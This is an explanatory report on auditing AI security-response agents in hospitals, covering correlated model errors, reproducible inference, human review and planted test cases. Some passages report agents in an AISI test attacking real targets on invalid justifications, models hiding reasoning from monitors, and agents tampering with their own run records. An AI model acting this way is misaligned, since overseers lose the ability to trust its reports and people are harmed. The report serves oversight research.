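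They were still far from a single shared failure. On the other 167 attack alerts, at least one design was right and at least one was wrong. A hospital that ran all five designs and escalated an alert whenever any of them flagged it would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks, or 88%, but would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts. Variety between designs can therefore help, but only if a hospital runs more than one and compares their verdicts.

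Most of the 26 shared misses were detectable. Tsegai and colleagues looked for attack alerts with a log line that was otherwise identical to a harmless one, and found only two among the 26. AIDA, an agent the team designed later, caught 23 of them with the same language model. The five designs seem to have shared a weakness in how they investigated, rather than lacking evidence or a capable enough model.

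These results may not carry over to products that hospitals use in late 2026. All five designs ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is well behind current ones, so a 40% miss rate is weak evidence of how a newer agent would perform. Each design was also tested on each alert only once, so the study can't show how often two copies of the same design would miss the same attack, which is the rate that matters when hundreds of hospitals buy one product. In addition, 20 of the 26 shared misses came from one activity, a scan for weaknesses in the website software WordPress, so a single misunderstanding of such scans could account for most of the overlap.

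### How different investigations can share one cause

One weakness that the designs shared may be their tendency, described earlier, to dismiss attacks after empty searches. They dismissed far fewer when at least one search returned records:

| Design | Attacks dismissed when no search returned records | Attacks dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
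| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |

On harmless alerts, by contrast, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. The five designs had 602 misses in total, and 211 of them followed an investigation that found nothing. Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records on 120 of the same attack alerts. Direct-Prompt escalated 85 of these and ReAct escalated 79. Two agents that investigate differently can thus reach similar verdicts once they have some evidence, and they can also make similar mistakes when they have none.

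Suppose a software upgrade changes the time zone that a hospital group's log database uses for its records. An attacker then runs the script from the earlier example on file servers in 200 hospitals. One agent searches for the backup account, another for the script's name and a third for connections to outside addresses. They all search the wrong hour and find nothing. The first agent reports that the account has shown no unusual activity, the second that the script is probably routine maintenance, and the third that no data has left the network. Read side by side, the reports look like separate judgements made for different reasons, although the upgrade caused all of them.

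Run-to-run variation can hide a common cause in the same way. Suppose agents are always right except on one kind of alert, where each run has a 10% chance of being wrong. On 99 nights out of 100, no machine raises such an alert. On the other night, a popular program changes and all 100,000 machines raise it, so about 10,000 agents make the same mistake. The average is again 100 errors a night, and the correlation is about 0.1. But an engineer who re-runs one of the wrong decisions will usually get the right answer, and may conclude that the error was random.

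In this example, the errors are independent for any one kind of alert, but correlated across nights because the kind of alert varies. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the same pattern in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. For any one question, the errors in a model's repeated answers were essentially unrelated to each other, but the answers tended to miss in the same direction because the model had a typical error on that question. Across all the questions, two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91.

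The formula for the value of repeated test runs also applies here. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models were worth about 1.65. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If each model's answers had been centred on the truth, the error would have fallen by at least 74%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the differences within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the error its members shared had barely changed. Agents that confer before a decision may therefore become more consistent without becoming more accurate. But the models were small and answered from memory. A response agent can look things up, which might correct a shared misconception or, as with the empty searches, introduce a new one.

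### Models from different companies

Hospitals might avoid shared errors by using agents built on different companies' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are. One of its datasets contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random.

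Models from the same company shared more errors, and accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. It compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and reports that the models' mistakes became more alike as they became more capable.

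For a hospital, this means that the fall in error rates overstates the gain from adding a second model as a check. Better models do not necessarily cause more shared failures in total, since they make fewer mistakes. The errors that remain may also be on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also studied decisions closer to those of a response agent. They had 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't measure shared error. But every hospital's agent could similarly overlook an attack that looks like routine maintenance.

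Newer evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models from October, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse than the best model partly because it counted weaker models equally, but it would have done much better if the models' errors had been independent.

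*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters. This correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprises too, and Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between them, so the models do seem to have more in common than people do.

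None of these studies shows whether a buyer could pick out models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that comparing what models write hardly helps. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, pairs whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning scored 0.141, while pairs whose answers were furthest apart scored 0.139.

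Comparing texts with a file-compression program was less intuitive but worked better. Such a program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. After correcting for how often each character occurred, Tieman and Markou found that the overlap in failures fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

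The finding suggests that varied reports are not a reliable sign of independent judgement, since two agents can describe an alert quite differently and still be likely to get it wrong together. However, Tieman and Markou tested models without tools, and they note that an agent's memory, tools and surrounding software may increase or reduce the differences.

### Programs written separately

Engineers tested the same premise long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails independently on 1 input in 1,000, the majority fails on about 3 in a million.

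Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar points whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked without discussing the task, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more tests.

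Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The shared faults were often subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. One of these versions failed 231 times and another only 37, because the rest of their code differed. The first version failed every time the second did, but the failure counts alone would not have suggested a common mistake.

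The result comes from one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, most of them written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that extra versions are useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work anyway. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether versions fail independently.

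*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Each of 23 models attempted the original specification in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Versions in different languages and from different companies' agents often failed on the same inputs, mainly because they made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

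Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in the million tests for a single version to 131 for a majority of three. But more than half of the single-version failures came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average would have been about 173. Voting almost completely masked that program's failures, but it could not correct a fault that two of the three versions shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

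Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from the same model achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures. The team read the faulty code and found that programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

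These experiments concern programs that an agent writes once, while a response agent makes a new decision on each alert. Its errors at different hospitals could be less correlated than the programs' errors, because hospitals have different logs and policies. They could also be more correlated, because an attacker can repeat whatever worked the first time. Nobody appears to have measured this for agents used at many organisations.

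Such a measurement would be hard to make for rare errors. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that different versions of a system's software fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. A security vendor would face the same difficulty even with its more modest targets. If two agents are each wrong on 1 alert in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 in a million. To confirm that they are not wrong together more often than this, the vendor would need to test them on about three million alerts without both being wrong on any of them.

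## Can a wrong decision be reproduced and audited afterwards?

An investigation starts from a single alert, unlike measuring a rare error, which takes many thousands. Suppose the hospital's agent isolated the file server on Sunday, the wards lost access to their documents, and on Monday the contractor confirmed that the archiving job was harmless. The hospital wants to know what went wrong and how likely it is to happen again. After the July 2024 crash, engineers could answer both questions by repeating the crash on a test machine. With an agent, "reproducing the decision" can mean replaying it, recomputing it or rerunning it, and each answers a different question.

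### Replay, recomputation and rerunning

In a replay, the investigator steps through the recorded case without running the model again. The surrounding program reads the model's stored outputs in order and receives the stored search results instead of contacting the network. The hospital might discover that the agent searched for an account called "backup-svc" when the real name was "svc-backup", found no records, and requested isolation two steps later. Replay also tests the ordinary code around the model. If the model named a laptop but the program isolated the server, that fault will recur in every replay.

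Recomputation means running the model again on the same input under the same conditions and checking whether it generates the same output, token for token. A match confirms that this model produced the recorded decision from the recorded input, so the record is complete and unaltered. This matters most if the hospital and its vendor disagree about what the agent received.

Rerunning means having the agent investigate the case from scratch many times, with random sampling left on. This shows how often the agent makes the mistake, and so whether Sunday's decision was a rare accident or its usual response to such a job.

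Reproducing a rare error takes many reruns. If the agent wrongly isolates the server in 1 of 200 runs, the chance that ten reruns include a wrong isolation is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%. An investigator who tries ten times will almost always get ten correct decisions and may conclude that the error was a passing glitch. By the formula for clean test runs, a 95% chance of seeing the error again takes about 600 reruns. Those runs would contain three errors on average, and that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 70.

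Common errors are much easier to study. In July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122 across several models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of them in 43 runs, which leaves one in the other 79. At Mythos 5's rate, ten reruns would have about a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. AISI's investigators often saw it again when they ran the model in simulated copies of the test.

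### What to store

The three methods need different records:

| What to store | Replay | Recomputation | Rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt, with the alert, instructions, policy and list of tools | yes | yes | yes |
| Every later model output, tool call and tool result | yes | yes | no |
| Actions carried out and human approvals | yes | no | no |
| Version of the surrounding program | yes | yes | yes |
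| Exact model version | no | yes | yes |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | no | yes | yes |
| Random seed | no | yes | no |
| Build of the inference engine, type and number of GPUs | no | yes | preferably |
| All the logs, tickets and device states that the agent could have looked up | no | no | yes |

The seed is the number from which the software generates its random draws, so the same seed gives the same draws. The inference engine is the program that runs the model on the GPUs.

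Rerunning the agent requires the widest copy of the hospital's data because the agent may run different searches each time. On Sunday it searched the login records, and the stored case contains those results. On a rerun it may search the change tickets, which the stored case doesn't contain. If that search runs on the hospital's live database, a ticket filed since Sunday may lead the agent to close the alert, and the investigator will wrongly conclude that the agent seldom makes this mistake.

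The agent may have checked data that changes quickly, such as which users were logged in, which machines were online, or whether an outside address had a bad reputation. To reproduce Sunday's decision on Monday, the hospital needs a snapshot of that data from Sunday. The surrounding program also has to give the agent Sunday's date and time.

The agent's own record needs little storage. An investigation that fills 100,000 tokens takes up about 400 kilobytes as text, so an organisation with 10,000 alerts a day would need roughly four gigabytes daily. The surrounding logs are far larger, and a hospital may have to choose how many days of them to keep.

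### What the customer of a hosted model can't fix

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, write a model's output as a function of everything that can change it:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt and s is the seed. M is the model's code and its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. D is the deployment, including the inference engine, its build and the GPUs. T is a set of tuning values the operator fixes in advance, and B is the state of the batch.

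If another company hosts the model, the customer chooses x and, if the provider accepts one, the seed s. The provider controls the rest. A seed alone doesn't make the output repeatable, because it fixes the random draws but not the scores they are applied to. Xin and colleagues turned off random sampling and changed only the load on a server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

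Asking for a dated version of the model helps, but the version name may not cover everything that affects the agent, such as the safety filter that changed in the case Noumi and colleagues described.

Providers also withdraw old models. Anthropic, for example, deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet within about 16 months of its release. Once a model is withdrawn, the customer can still replay its old decisions but can't recompute or rerun them. A lawsuit over a hospital incident could easily start after that point.

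The hospital may not even have the full prompt, since its security vendor wrote the standing instructions and may keep them secret. In that case the hospital has the logs, the vendor has the prompts and the surrounding program, and the model's provider has the weights and the hardware. All three would have to cooperate to recompute Sunday's decision, and the hospital would be wise to arrange this by contract in advance. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can store everything in the table, but its model will be some months behind the best.

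### How deterministic inference works and what it costs

Recomputation fails on an ordinary server mainly because rounding depends on the size of the batch. Random sampling is easier to make repeatable. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a function in SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine, that derives all its randomness from the seed. An agent can therefore sample at a temperature of 1 and still produce the same output again, as long as its scores are the same.

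SGLang and another popular engine, vLLM, now have optional modes that use batch-invariant arithmetic. These modes are slow because they use one conservative routine for each operation, whatever the load. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode generated 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second than its standard mode. The slow routines also apply to the whole batch. In one test, a server handled 11 ordinary requests at 931 tokens per second, but when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, their combined rate fell to 415.

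LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens the fast way and then checks them. After every few dozen tokens, the same model processes them again in a block of fixed size, so the engine always adds the numbers in the same order. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If the two versions first differ at the 20th token, LLM-42 keeps the first 19, takes the 20th from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. The check takes little time because a model can process existing tokens all at once but must generate new ones one at a time.

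LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second, within 3% of the standard speed, when one in 11 requests needed a repeatable answer. When every request needed one, it had to regenerate at most 11% of the tokens. The first result is more relevant to security agents on a large shared service, where their requests are probably a small part of the traffic.

A hospital that wants to be able to reproduce a wrong decision has to run the server in deterministic mode from the start. The agent made Sunday's decision with the fast arithmetic, so a deterministic recomputation on Monday might give a different result.

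Detent keeps the fast routines but stops the engine from switching between them. Many of these routines give the same result whatever the batch, but an ordinary engine picks a different routine, or different settings for it, as the batch grows, and two routines can round the same sum differently. Detent analyses the code that makes the choice, finds the fewest values that the operator has to hold constant, and tunes them for the expected traffic. On two open models, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long with Detent as on the standard engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes.

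These tuning values, the T in the formula, then become part of the audit record. If the vendor retunes its servers in the spring, it must keep the old values to recompute the winter's decisions.

Batch size is not the only condition that can change the arithmetic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if, under a fixed model and deployment, the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler always lead to identical scores, bit for bit. They tested this under four kinds of change:

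- the other requests in the batch
- the way the engine divides a long prompt into pieces
- the reuse of stored calculations from an earlier request
- whether the model is generating a text or reading one that already exists

The last of these matters for audits, because the quickest way to check a recorded decision is to have the model read the whole record at once. On a small Llama model, three of the four deterministic set-ups of vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison. The fourth matched on only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generating and reading. On a small Gemma model, all four set-ups failed some comparisons of every kind. Such differences would rarely change a verdict, but they would prevent an exact check.

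Vosti, the team's engine, fixes every routine in advance. Computer-checked proofs show that its scheduling and stored calculations don't affect the scores, although the proofs assume that some components, such as the compiler, are correct. All 5,488 comparisons across seven models matched. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or either engine's standard mode.

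The measured overheads come from open models of at most 70 billion parameters on a few GPUs, so they are only a rough guide to the overhead for the largest commercial models. Gond and colleagues write that operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification, not for serving customers.

A hospital that doesn't need an exact match can use a check that needs fewer resources, provided that its agent used greedy decoding and the investigator can see the model's scores. The investigator runs the recorded text through the model once and checks that each recorded token had the highest score or close to it. A forged or incomplete record would probably fail this check even on an ordinary engine.

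### What identical recomputation leaves unexplained

If the recomputation reproduces the isolation request token for token, the hospital knows that its record is complete but not why the agent made the mistake. Engineers found a plainly wrong step in CrowdStrike's crash dump, but the agent's request came from billions of multiplications and additions, none of which was an error. Qin and colleagues similarly note that an engine can satisfy their definition while repeating a wrong result perfectly.

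Recomputation also doesn't show how likely the agent was to isolate the server, because it gives the same result whether the agent would do so in 1 run out of 200 or in all of them.

The investigator can learn more by restarting the agent from different points in the recorded case, with new random draws each time. Suppose that 20 restarts from the beginning all end with a closed alert, as do 20 from just after the first search, but 12 of 20 from just after the misspelled search end in isolation. The misspelled search therefore led to the wrong decision. Finding this took 60 runs, a tenth of the number needed just to see the error again from the beginning. If the agent makes that search in about 1 run out of 120 and then isolates the server 60% of the time, the overall error rate is about 1 in 200. One possible repair is to have the surrounding program reject searches for accounts that don't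 exist.

The investigator can test a suspected cause in the same way by changing the input. They correct the spelling in the stored case, supply the records that the search should have found, and restart the agent 20 more times. One rerun with the corrected text would not be enough, because a change of wording alone can reverse a close verdict.

### Whether the agent's written reasoning is good evidence

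This work is necessary because the hospital can't rely on the agent's own account. Current models usually generate a chain of thought, text that works through the problem before the answer, and a response agent then adds a report on its verdict.

There is a good argument for trusting the chain of thought on hard problems. A model performs a limited number of successive calculations for each token, so a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this argument and concludes that models need to write out their reasoning for hard tasks.

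The argument does not apply to anything that a model can work out without writing, and that range is growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report for AISI, found that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some of them faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Many alerts probably need less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, though a model's skill at mental arithmetic may not carry over to reading logs.

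AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to omit content, the test doesn't show how often they omit something important in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored, so a hospital that tells its agent that auditors will read the log may get a shorter one.

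The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improves the model's ability to reason without written steps. Later training can increase the model's control over what it writes. The study describes its measures of both abilities as imperfect but predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

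Even long, detailed reasoning may not be what led to the decision. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* describes 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues, who found that models often gave answers inconsistent with their stated reasoning. Answers matched the reasoning more closely for smaller models and harder tasks, which fits the argument that models write down what they can't work out otherwise.

AISI's investigation of its own incident gives a recent example. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified an attack by claiming, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

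Asking the agent on Monday why it isolated a server on Sunday is not enough to establish the cause. The model has no memory of Sunday's computation beyond the text it receives, so it writes a new explanation from that record. The explanation may be sensible but unrelated to the actual cause.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor (2026) calls it the most informative signal currently available for monitoring, but says it is under significant pressure. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites an argument by the evaluation group METR that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is not strictly faithful.

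For an audit, the agent's written reasoning is most useful as a list of claims to check. If the agent wrote that the backup account had contacted an unfamiliar address, the investigator can look for that connection in the stored search results. If it isn't there, the investigator has found an error. Even if it is there, it may not have influenced the decision. To test this, the investigator can remove the connection from the stored case and restart the agent 20 times. If the agent isolates the server as often as before, it didn't need the connection to reach its decision.

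These checks depend on a record that the agent can't alter. 凤凰网科技 mentions that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own run records, although their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases. The surrounding program should therefore write the record where the agent has no permission to change it. AIDA, the agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed, keeps an append-only record.

### Which logging duties apply

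As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act does not yet require anyone to keep such records for a response agent, and it may never require them for most response agents. The Act's record-keeping rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The version adopted in 2024 requires these systems to log events automatically, and requires both the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs for at least six months.

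The EU postponed the high-risk rules when it amended the Act in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The technical standards are also late, and only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

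The closest entry in Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission lists critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A hospital's file server doesn't obviously belong in that entry. The Act's explanatory text also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The law firm McCann FitzGerald reports in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the Commission's draft guidelines take the same position.

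The agent could arguably count as a safety component, because the amended definition, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and cutting off patient records could do that. But for the rules to apply, the agent would still have to be part of a regulated product or serve one of the listed uses. The 2026 amendment, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also makes a system's safety function depend on its provider's intended purpose, so a vendor that sells its agent purely as a cybersecurity tool is likely to stay outside the rules. If the agent also assessed employees' behaviour at work, it might fall under the separate Annex III entry on employment.

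Other laws require security logs in general. The US health-privacy law HIPAA, for example, requires hospitals to record activity on systems that hold electronic patient data. A log entry stating that the agent isolated the server at 2:14 might satisfy such a rule, but it would not be enough even to replay the decision.

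## How would scattered errors be noticed before they add up?

Someone will rerun a case only if they already suspect that the decision was wrong. People suspected the faulty CrowdStrike file almost at once, because computers crashed all over the world.

A response agent's errors attract far less attention. If the agent isolates the hospital's file server by mistake, ward staff complain to the hospital's own IT desk, which reconnects the server and closes the ticket, and the vendor may never hear of it. If the agent dismisses a real theft, nobody complains, because everything still works. The hospital may learn of the theft weeks later from a ransom demand, and by then nobody may remember the alert.

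The security system's own records can also be wrong. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that in live scans of infected computers, the endpoint security software had already marked 51% as mitigated. That figure covers endpoint products in general, not response agents, but it shows that a closed case is poor evidence that the threat is gone.

### What a staged rollout catches

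Engineers call the first, small group of machines in a staged rollout a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* says a trial on this group should detect bad releases with high confidence and let good ones through without false alarms.

A group of 1,000 machines easily meets the first requirement for a file that crashes every ordinary computer. It also works for less common faults. If a fault occurs only with a program that 1 machine in 100 has, the group will contain about ten such machines. The chance that it contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

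An agent that makes a harmful error on 1 decision in 10,000 will probably pass the same trial. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Even then, the vendor may put a single error down to bad luck, especially if a rerun gives the right answer. To suspect a pattern, it needs at least two:

| Decisions in the trial | Chance of at least one error | Chance of at least two |
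|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 96% |

If the agent passes and then makes ten million decisions a day for all the vendor's customers, it will make about 1,000 harmful errors a day. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that somebody recognises each error. That is reasonable when the agent wrongly isolates a server, but not when it dismisses a real attack.

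The trial would be just as likely to miss a faulty rule with a very rare trigger. If the fault occurs only with a program found on 1 machine in 10,000, the chance of catching it is again 9.5%. But the rule will fail every time on the machines that have the program, so their owners can report a fault that engineers can reproduce.

A staged rollout is still worthwhile for an agent because some changes cause many bad decisions at once. If an edit to the prompt made the agent isolate every server that runs a new script, the first group of customers would notice within a day.

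### Whether human reviewers notice

Many security teams have a person check the agent's verdicts, which should catch errors that the trial missed. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this for Microsoft, which makes the agent. He recruited 167 professional analysts to judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (messages that trick people into opening harmful links or revealing passwords). One group worked without the agent, and another could see its verdict and a short explanation.

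The agent had judged all the sample emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. For example, he labelled some malicious emails "non-malicious" and attached a plausible justification. Analysts who saw these false labels missed 46% of the malicious emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. Each analyst received only one such email, so the percentages represent roughly 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52, but a difference this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

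This trial is probably the source of a claim on the Russian website SecurityLab. Antipov's article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (2026) reports that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks. The ratio in Bono's figures is 2.7.

The agent's false alarms had much less effect. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed, compared with 48% who reached the same wrong answer without it. Analysts seem to have investigated emails the agent called malicious but checked less carefully when it called them harmless. This pattern is worse for noticing scattered errors than the reverse would be, because a missed attack produces no complaint.

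Bono's data don't fully support his conclusion that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent considers harmless. He reasons that analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway, but reviewers still caught 54% of the planted misses, and without a review nobody would have caught any. Whether the review is worth the labour depends on how often the agent is wrong. Reviewing 1,000 closed emails at two minutes each takes 33 hours. If 50 of them are malicious, reviewers who perform as they did in the trial will catch 27. If only one is malicious, they have about an even chance of catching it. In both cases, they will also wrongly flag more than 130 harmless emails.

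Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this excessive trust in a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. As agents improve, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

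Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was weak or absent. Bono's result counts against this, because his participants were professionals doing a realistic task and their pay depended partly on accuracy. But their pay also depended on speed, which may have discouraged them from checking.

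*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) compares the verdicts of an AI assistant and human analysts in a working security operations centre. They reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, and each time the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which said a particular piece of malware was on a computer because the alert linked to a sample of it as background reading.

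The study treats that correction as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant. But none of the seven disagreements involved an analyst overturning an all-clear. Either the assistant's all-clears were right, or the analysts accepted wrong ones, and comparing verdicts can't show which. The transcripts of the assistant's work also contained failures that the comparison missed.

### Re-examining closed alerts

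To find out how often an agent wrongly closes alerts, a hospital can have analysts re-examine a random sample of the alerts the agent closed. The sample has to be random because analysts who pick for themselves will look at alerts that already seem suspicious.

An organisation might get 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them caused by attacks, and its agent might wrongly close two of those ten. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert can re-examine about 100 closed alerts a day, chosen at random. That is 1% of the total, so the analyst will find one missed attack every 50 days on average. The other 99 missed in that time will go unnoticed. Finding two a week would take about 21 full-time analysts. A random audit of any affordable size can therefore estimate the agent's error rate over many months, but it will stop few attacks.

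The organisation can find more missed attacks by sampling suspicious categories more heavily. Agents have dismissed far more attacks after empty searches, so suppose 500 of the daily closures follow an empty search and contain half of the missed attacks. If the analyst takes 80 of the 100 alerts reviewed each day from this group and 20 from the other 9,500, the analyst will find a missed attack about every six days.

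To estimate the total number of missed attacks from this uneven sample, the organisation has to weight each one the auditors find. A missed attack found in the first group adds 500/80, or about six, to the estimate, and one found in the second adds 9,500/20, or 475. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the auditors find even one in the second group. Auditors learn less about other errors when they concentrate more closely on the ones they expect.

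The auditors also make mistakes. They should not see the agent's verdict, since a false all-clear misled nearly half of Bono's analysts. But the analysts who worked without the agent did poorly too, wrongly flagging 35% of the harmless emails. At that rate, auditing 100 closed alerts a day would produce about 35 false findings daily and one real finding every two months. Careful auditors with more time would surely do better, but somebody would still have to check each finding.

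Audits can't catch some errors because the evidence is missing. Antipov gives the example of a network log that never arrived. Without it, neither the agent nor an auditor who opens the case later can know whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server.

### Planting cases with known answers

Planted cases avoid most of this labour. The surrounding program inserts a recorded or simulated attack into the agent's queue and compares the agent's verdict with the known answer. It also has to intercept any response, so that the agent doesn't isolate a real server because of a planted attack.

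Planting twenty attacks a day gives 600 a month, twice as many as the organisation's real attacks, and nobody has to judge them afterwards. If the agent normally misses 20% of them, it will miss about 120 a month, give or take 20. A rise to 30% would mean 180 misses, well outside that range. Planted harmless jobs, such as the contractor's archiving script, can reveal a rise in wrongful isolations in the same way.

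Planted cases test only for errors that somebody has imagined. Planted alerts may also look artificial, for instance if the computer in the alert has no history in the logs, and the agent may then treat them differently from real ones. Designers therefore have to refresh them, which offsets some of the labour saved on judging verdicts.

### Pooling reports and keeping a running total

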